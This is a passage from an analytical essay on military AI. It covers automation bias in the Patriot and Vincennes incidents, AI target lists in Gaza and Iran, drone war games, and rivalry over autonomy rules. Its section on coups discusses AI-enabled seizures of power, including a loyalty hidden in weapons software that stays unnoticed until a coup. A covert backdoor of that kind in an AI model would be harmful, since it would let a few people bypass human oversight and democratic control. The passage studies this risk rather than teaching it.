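The problem is probably worse with real military systems than in the experiment. The experiment's algorithm was often wrong, and an army is unlikely to buy one that unreliable. Lyell and Coiera (2016), a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

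### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating the Patriot ground-based air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as a missile that attacks radars. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and no link to their headquarters that could have corrected the error. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

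On 2 April a Patriot unit fired on what its screens showed as a ballistic missile. The target was an American F/A-18, and the pilot died. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the first accident the unit had kept its launchers on standby as a safeguard. When the apparent missile approached, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

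A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The panel also pointed to a base-rate problem like the one with the drone over the village. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. If the software had misidentified an aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it would have produced about four false alarms for nine real missiles.

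The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was sending a military code and descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

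According to the US Navy's inquiry, one operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft still on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield. Others expected an attack and interpreted their readings to fit that expectation. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the possible threat to deciding to fire, far more than a crew has against a sea-skimming missile. That was long enough to compare two altitude readings, but the large display did not show altitude. The inquiry recommended giving crews the option to show it there.

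The inquiry indicates that Aegis's measurements were correct and that people misidentified the aircraft from them. This is a narrower claim than the one Kahn and colleagues make, which is that Aegis itself correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this.

Teaching crews to distrust the computer in response to the Patriot accidents would make a mistake like the Vincennes crew's more likely. Both crews lacked a quick, independent way to check a particular track. A working link to headquarters might have provided one for the Patriot crew, and a better display might have done so for the Vincennes crew.

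### Target lists in Gaza

With decision-support systems, supervision comes before the moment of firing, when officers review a list of suggested targets, perhaps hours before an attack.

The Israeli army has used at least two such systems in Gaza since October 2023. Lavender, mentioned earlier, marks suspected fighters, and Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Few dispute that the army used them, but there is disagreement about how officers checked the results.

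In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army accepted its output although it knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Officers also said that commanders allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking fighter.

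If the numbers are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, and checking them for 20 minutes each would take over 12,000 hours. The number of reviewers therefore limits how carefully they can check each person, whatever the rules require.

The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. It also said it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm. Without the army's records, outsiders cannot test its reply or the officers' accounts.

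Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds per strike is probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, automation bias is the wrong explanation, because a commander who knowingly accepts a 10 per cent error rate has decided how many mistakes to tolerate rather than trusted the software too much. More careful review by his subordinates would not change that decision.

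### Target lists in the Iran war

The United States used Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff prepare and coordinate attacks. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

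American forces hit over 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. In a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, the Pentagon said that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may well be true, but how much that person could check remains unclear.

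### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Reports in March gave at least 175 deaths. The school stood beside buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to the same compound. Just Security calls the navy's buildings a lawful target. Commercial satellite images show separating walls and entrances in place by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018.

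Unnamed American officials have said since March that the United States carried out the strike by mistake. The Intercept (2026) reported a preliminary finding of a "targeting error" involving long outdated coordinates from another defence agency. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon says its investigation continues, but in October its officials planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The detailed explanations of the error therefore still come from anonymous sources.

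The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described several failures. The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time for checks. Defense Secretary Hegseth had earlier cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, including from ten people to one at Central Command. None of these staff reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

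There was another optional check, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. Some accounts are also hard to reconcile. *Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, says The New York Times found that staff had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, so the ones staff used were probably somewhat older, or whoever examined them missed the signs.

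AI's role in the strike is disputed. Officials cited by Bloomberg say some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replies that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were responsible. According to Military Times, they pointed to old data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear.

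Three sources told CNN, however, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, or reached different people, but the remedies would differ. Staff who expect warnings that never come need to know what the software does not check, while those who override correct warnings need more time, or a commander who will not let them skip the recheck.

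No public evidence shows that software alone mistook a school for a naval base. Old data can cause such an error without any AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers got the location of their intended target wrong and their databases still listed the embassy at its former address. The most plausible charge against Maven is that it sped a wrong entry through the process while some of its users assumed it would catch such errors. That would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test.

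The legal judgement depends less on AI, because the duty to check a target is the same with or without software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike the same day. The finding does not bind any court. When Bloomberg asked about the strike, a senior American official said that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address whether it checked enough.

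### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, found that adding a second person did not reduce errors in a flight simulation. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. In a separate study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

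Letting trainees see the machine make mistakes also helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. People who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly than those who had only been told the computer might be wrong, but even they did not check everything. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had been taught to trust their system.

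Explaining a machine's advice is a less reliable way to prevent misplaced trust. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make users verify the output for themselves. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that slowed users down, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the computer's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but users liked them least, and an army under time pressure might well switch them off.

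Since the strike in Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. The function could prevent a similar mistake. It could also strengthen people's assumption that Maven will find any error, which would make them even less likely to catch one that it misses.

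A long target list is also hard to check because almost every entry is correct. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses.

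Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into real scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A military headquarters could do the same by planting a few out-of-date entries in the target lists its staff review, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks. It would remove them before the lists went any further. It could then compare how many the staff catch when given 20 seconds per target and when given 20 minutes. No armed force is known to have published such figures.

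## What changes when no soldier is at risk

A government that wants to fight usually needs its public to accept that some soldiers will die, and it needs its soldiers to carry out orders. Both needs give a society some control over its armed forces. An army that relied on robots would need less consent from either group, because the public would have fewer deaths to accept and robots do whatever their software and operators allow.

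### Whether fewer casualties make war easier to start

The argument that robots lower the threshold for war has four premises:

1. People become less willing to support a war as more of their own soldiers die.
2. Leaders who depend on that support therefore avoid some wars or end them sooner.
3. Robots reduce the number of their own soldiers who die.
4. Nothing else that restrains leaders grows enough to make up for this.

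John Mueller, an American political scientist, provided the classic evidence for the first premise in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). Support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. By that rule, robots that prevented nine casualties in ten would keep support about 15 points higher. But expectations of victory also matter. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler argued in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win.

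A guest post in The American Prospect cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes against terrorist suspects overseas. That figure alone does not show that people approved because the strikes used drones, since many of them might also have approved of strikes by crewed aircraft.

Survey experiments deal with this problem by describing the same operation to everyone and randomly varying how the military would carry it out. Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of them with Americans in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Respondents supported drone attacks more than attacks by ground troops, though Walsh and Schulzke describe the overall effects as "important but nuanced". A respondent who reads that the government chose drones may guess that the mission was too dangerous for troops, and then judge the troops' mission more harshly. Respondents also face no consequences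 for their answers, because the operation is imaginary.

The second premise applies mainly to governments that voters can remove. Even under those governments, the absence of risk can weaken the legislature as well as public opposition. A 1973 American law, the War Powers Resolution, requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue its air campaign in Libya without that approval. It said the campaign did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its strikes on boats that it said were smuggling drugs. It pointed out that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans.

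The third premise holds as long as the enemy has no other way to hit back. An enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may attack the operators' base or a city.

People also object to killing foreign civilians. Johns and Davies ran four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, in which higher civilian death tolls consistently, though moderately, reduced support for military action. beSpacific (2013) reproduced the abstract of a study with two more experiments, in which the possibility of civilian deaths reduced support more than the possibility of military deaths or of failure did. The study's author argued that people expect precision weapons to spare civilians and are less forgiving when they don't. This restraint depends on the public learning about the deaths, and a government can stay silent for months about whom a missile killed abroad, whereas it has to tell a soldier's family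 that he has died.

The premises are plausible for small operations by democracies against enemies who can't retaliate. They are much less plausible for large wars, in which a government has many other things to fear.

### War games with a lost aircraft

Even if governments send machines more readily than soldiers, large wars will not necessarily become more common, because a government may also react more calmly to losing a machine than to losing a soldier. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

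In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference on 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. The teams played American planners in a crisis between two invented countries. One country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and the wreckage fell inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to propose a response.

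None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike. They suggested diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. Some players joked about the missing crew, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft proposed strikes, and two also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

There were only seven games, but all three teams with a crewed aircraft proposed strikes and none of the four with a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, three proposals to strike would have come from exactly those three teams only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar case. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

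The players were officers and other defence staff, who do not face elections, and no opposing team reacted to their plans. But a president has behaved much as they did. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) combines the two effects, arguing that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. A Boston University report of his talk, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, describes the first effect as moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they bear fewer of the consequences. Rivals may also take more risks. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders are more willing to shoot at a drone when they expect little retaliation.

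Whether drones make serious wars more or less likely depends on which is larger, the drop in risk per mission or the rise in the number of missions. Suppose a country would fly 10 crewed missions near a rival's border, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a serious fight, for an expected 0.5 fights. If drones cut the chance to 2 per cent, the expected number is 0.4 if the country flies 20 missions and 0.8 if it flies 40. The war games provide evidence about the risk per mission but not about how many missions a country would fly.

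They also concern a state that has lost a machine. If a machine has killed a state's people, that state does not have the same reason for restraint, and armed robots are meant to kill people.

### Soldiers who refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

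*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines how often such disobedience matters. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. Campaigns that were mainly nonviolent succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. Both kinds did much better when members of the security forces refused orders or changed sides, and large nonviolent campaigns were the most likely to cause this. A soldier is more likely to hesitate when facing an unarmed crowd that may include his neighbours or relatives.

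Cause and effect may be partly reversed in this pattern, because soldiers also desert governments that already look doomed. Refusal also often fails. In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The leadership found others willing to take over, and in June the army killed hundreds of people or more. Soldiers also carry out most coups, so their independence can endanger an elected government as well as protect it.

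### Coups with obedient machines

A coup usually begins with a small part of the army, and the plotters need the rest to join them or at least stay in barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. This is why plotters rush to the broadcasting station to announce that they have already won. When a group of French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle asked the troops by radio to disobey them. Many conscripts did, and the coup collapsed within days.

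Robots would make this kind of persuasion unnecessary. A plotter who controlled the command system of a large robot force would not have to convince thousands of soldiers that he was going to win, and no broadcast could change whom the robots obeyed. Tom Davidson discusses this danger in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a paper that year, he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that artificial intelligence could let a few do without them. A head of state could openly order machines built to be loyal to him alone. Someone with access to the software could also hide a loyalty in it that nobody notices until the coup.

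One safeguard is to divide the authority to deploy the robots among several officials. Suppose a large deployment inside the country needs the codes of at least three out of five officials, and each has a 20 per cent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that three or more join is about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single official. But if the president can appoint all five, they will not be independent. An army must also be able to act when an enemy has killed some of the officials, so it needs a backup procedure, and a plotter would try to use it.

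Designers could also make the machines refuse certain orders, such as firing on a crowd or entering the parliament. The machines could refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, provided that coup plotters cannot change the software. Somebody would still have to decide who may update the software, and a robot that uses a camera to recognise crowds can make the same mistakes as one that recognises trucks.

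The most reassuring fact for now is that robots still need large crews, as Ukraine's do, and anyone in a crew can refuse to take part. Better software would reduce the number of operators first, and technicians would probably be needed for longer. But a refusal by technicians would take effect slowly. Robots that can run for a day without maintenance might be enough to take a capital, since coups often succeed or fail within a day or two. Suppressing a mass movement for months would require mechanics, electricians and factory workers to agree to provide charging, repairs and spare parts.

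Obedient machines could also protect a democracy. If the French government had commanded a robot force in 1961, the generals in Algiers might never have attempted a coup. The danger depends largely on how many people must agree before the force can act, and on whether one person chooses them all.

### The moral case for replacing soldiers

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former air force officer, gave the best-known argument for sending machines in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve a good aim in a way that safer means cannot. Few people would defend an officer who sent a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand when a working robot was available. By this reasoning, if an air strike is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander is obliged to use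 the drone.

This claim goes further than saying that drones are allowed, because it means that anyone who objects to using them in a justified war has to explain to a pilot's family what her death would have achieved. The same reasoning applies to Ukrainian soldiers who carry supplies along roads that drones watch all day. Even if safer wars are easier to start, it seems wrong to expose soldiers to avoidable danger so that their deaths will restrain politicians.

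The duty Strawser describes applies only to justified military action, and he was writing about remotely controlled aircraft. That duty is therefore a weak argument for letting software choose the target, except where jamming or a lack of time leaves no other way to keep soldiers safe.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued for more autonomous machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His argument began with how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the army's medical service, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians themselves.

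Arkin pointed out that a robot has no friends to avenge and does not panic. It can also hold its fire until someone shoots at it, because losing a robot is acceptable, while a soldier who is unsure about an approaching car may feel that he has to shoot first. A robot could record what it sees, including crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin proposed software that checks each attack against the laws of war and blocks those that break them. He expected this to result in fewer violations than people commit, though not to prevent them all.

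Arkin's claim remains a prediction, and removing fear has not always had the effect he hopes for. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had hunted civilians along the Dnipro river in the Kherson region, killing almost 150 people. It called these killings crimes against humanity. The crews flew the drones from relative safety and could see their victims on a screen. Arkin's software might have blocked these human decisions, but an army that wants to kill civilians would not install it.

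### Dignity, mercy and the risk to civilians

Some critics object to machines that kill people even if the machines make fewer mistakes than people do. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for and against it in that situation. A machine can sort sensor readings, but he does not count this as judging that someone should die. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power over life and death. He called for a pause in their development.

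Sparrow, who had earlier made the argument about responsibility, wrote in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that even enemies in war owe each other some recognition as people, and that someone who leaves the killing to a machine fails to give it. He accepted that what counts as respect here depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of a corpse.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that soldiers who die under ordinary artillery fire receive no individual consideration either. The gunner may know only a map reference. If long-range shelling does not violate the soldiers' dignity, the critics need to explain why an attack by a machine does. They can answer that the gunner at least decides to fire at that place and time, but that decision shows the soldiers rather little respect.

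The disagreement is sharpest if Arkin turns out to be right. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill six. Someone who rejects the machines on grounds of dignity has to accept four more deaths, even though those four people would probably have put survival first. If the machines are no better than soldiers, dignity is a good reason to prefer soldiers. Dignity is hardly relevant to a weapon that attacks only radars or missiles.

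A related worry is that replacing soldiers with robots would remove mercy. In *Army of None*, Scharre, the former Ranger, describes a girl of about five or six who walked round his sniper team in Afghanistan with a few goats, apparently reporting its position to the Taliban. Nobody on the team considered shooting her. He thinks the law might have allowed it, and a robot that only applied the law might have fired. Designers could add a rule about children, but they would have to anticipate each such case.

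Protecting soldiers can also move the danger to civilians. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO aircraft flew mostly above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences, and NATO lost nobody in combat. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO bombs. Flying lower might have let some pilots identify their targets better, but it would have put them in more danger. Martin Shaw, a British sociologist, later called this kind of fighting "risk-transfer war".

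Robots could let a commander protect civilians without risking a pilot, because he can send a drone low and have it wait before firing. Whether he does depends on what he values. If drones are scarce or he is in a hurry, he may be no more willing to risk a drone for the sake of civilians than he was to risk a pilot.

### Public opinion in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 adults to rate six military uses of artificial intelligence from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Respondents also said, on a similar scale, how far they agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries.

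The table gives average answers for three of the uses and for that statement:

| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide about life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
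| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous weapon was the least popular of the six uses everywhere, but it scored below the midpoint only in Britain. The same respondents strongly agreed with a principle that seems to forbid it. The question's wording may explain part of this, because it described a "defence system" on a battlefield, which sounds more like protection than attack. Jungherr and colleagues expect people would object more to an offensive weapon.

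People's general opinion of artificial intelligence predicted their answers best. Those who rated its benefits to society one point higher rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, with other attitudes, age, sex and education held constant. Those who were one point more willing to accept military force rated the uses 0.17 points higher. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy was linked to lower ratings for the autonomous weapon, but had almost no association with the average for all six uses. People who saw greater risks in artificial intelligence were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that other countries would have it, though the survey cannot test that explanation. None of the survey's questions mentioned whether the machines would save soldiers' lives.

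The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have seen such weapons in use. Many respondents also had no opinion. In France, 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who opposed lethal autonomy in principle were more likely to give no ratings, so the averages probably overstate support somewhat.

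## How rivalry loosens the rules armed forces set themselves

Governments, like voters, fear that other countries will get military artificial intelligence first. This fear can weaken human control because armed forces write most of the rules on it themselves. A defence ministry decides which weapons need a review, how long the review may take and who must approve an attack, and it can relax these rules without asking other countries.

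### A game between two states

In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two rival states each choose between keeping a person's approval for every attack and letting their machines attack without it.

A state that automates against a rival that keeps control gains an advantage s, perhaps because jamming no longer stops its drones, and the rival loses s. Automating also costs a state a in accidents, such as shooting down its own aircraft. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and only the accidents remain. With s = 5 and a = 2, the results are as follows, with the first state's result given first:

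| | Second state keeps control | Second state automates |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps control | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| First state automates | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the second state keeps control, the first gets 3 by automating and 0 by keeping control. If the second state automates, the first gets −2 by automating and −5 by keeping control. The first state is therefore 3 better off automating in either case, and the same is true of the second. So both automate and get −2, although both would have got 0 by keeping control. The gain of 3 from automating is s − a, so both states keep control if the harm from accidents, a, is greater than the value of the advantage, s.

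Economists call the first case a prisoner's dilemma. BTW Media reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used that term for military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, where the United States and China declined to back even a non-binding statement.

Governments act on their estimates of s and a, which may be wrong. If the true advantage is 1 and both sides think it is 5, both automate and lose 2, even though automating would have left either state worse off even if its rival had not automated (1 − 2 = −1). Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. Autonomy is harder to detect in photographs, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

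States may also ignore harm to others. If accidents do 6 units of harm, 4 of them to foreign civilians, a government that counts only its own 2 will automate. Crootof proposes making states pay for wrongful deaths abroad, which would add to the cost they consider.

The advantage of autonomy grows when jamming gets worse or soldiers become scarce, though good decoys reduce it. One FPV drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so an army short of soldiers has much to gain from software that replaces some of those people.

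In a June letter to the Pentagon, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that friendly fire by an autonomous weapon could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a system the United States had fielded in a hurry.

Rivals who meet repeatedly have a better chance of keeping control, because each can threaten to automate if the other does. Suppose a state gives next year's result a weight w compared with this year's, so that w = 0.9 means it values next year almost as much. If it secretly automates, it gains 3 a year for the k years its rival takes to notice, and then both lose 2 a year for good. Cheating doesn't pay if

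3(1 + w + … + wᵏ⁻¹) ≤ 2(wᵏ + wᵏ⁺¹ + …),

which simplifies to wᵏ ≥ 0.6. If the rival notices after one year, a weight of 0.6 is enough. If it takes four years, the weight has to be at least 0.88. Restraint is therefore fragile when the difference between the two kinds of weapon is a few lines of software, and anything that helps rivals detect the change sooner makes restraint easier.

### Fast machines in a crisis

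The game so far leaves out the worst accident, a war that neither side wanted. Suppose that once both sides have automated, a crisis has a 4 per cent chance of becoming a war that reduces each side's payoff by 100. This reduces each side's expected payoff by 4, so automating against an automated rival now gives −6, slightly worse than the −5 from keeping control.

This helps only partly. A state now prefers to keep control if it is sure its rival will automate, but each would still like to be the only one that automates. The game is now "chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and one wins by convincing the other that he won't swerve. A government might therefore automate its forces early and make sure that everyone knows.

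*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a war game set in a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines then led to unintended escalation. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially those meant to calm things down. The game illustrates how such escalation could happen, though a single game with invented weapons cannot show how likely it is.

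Fast programs already react to one another in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because of automated trading. An exchange's automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Scharre compares this with war in *Army of None* and points out that two warring armies have no outside authority to impose such a pause.

People can escalate a crisis too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But a person may doubt an alarm that a machine would act on. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

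With nuclear weapons, the harm from an accident so clearly outweighs the advantage that even rivals have partly agreed on limits. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Many participants at a UN discussion of military AI in Geneva in 2026 took the same view, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), though they reached no consensus on what to do about AI in conventional war.

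### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States publishes more of its rules than its main rivals do, so it is the easiest country in which to test whether rivalry loosens them. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to perform reliably in realistic conditions, according to a summary by the Department of War, as the Pentagon has also been called since 2025.

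Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before forces receive them. The 2023 revision clarified which weapons need this approval (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023) and set up a working group to help the officials with their reviews (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

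The directive's restrictions are limited. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with supervised guns like Phalanx that defend ships and bases against incoming objects. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. Horowitz, who headed the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not cover mines, cyber tools or systems that are not themselves weapons, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets.

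Outsiders also can't tell how often officials have refused a weapon, because the Pentagon won't discuss the review of any particular one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has demanded somewhat more information through a section of the 2026 defence act on notifying Congress of waivers, listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

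Rivalry has been part of the American debate over lethal autonomous weapons for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the argument that the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do. That argument is relevant even under a cautious policy, because the directive does not rule these weapons out.

### The targeting doctrine and the missed deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which covers how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. In a new chapter on the future, described in Bloomberg's article on NDTV, the Pentagon expects to move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used earlier, humans would go from "in the loop" to "on the loop". According to the chapter,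 the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

That sentence is close to the reasoning in the two-state game, but it describes only what "may" happen, and the doctrine does not authorise any weapon. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, makes commanders responsible for following the law of war, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

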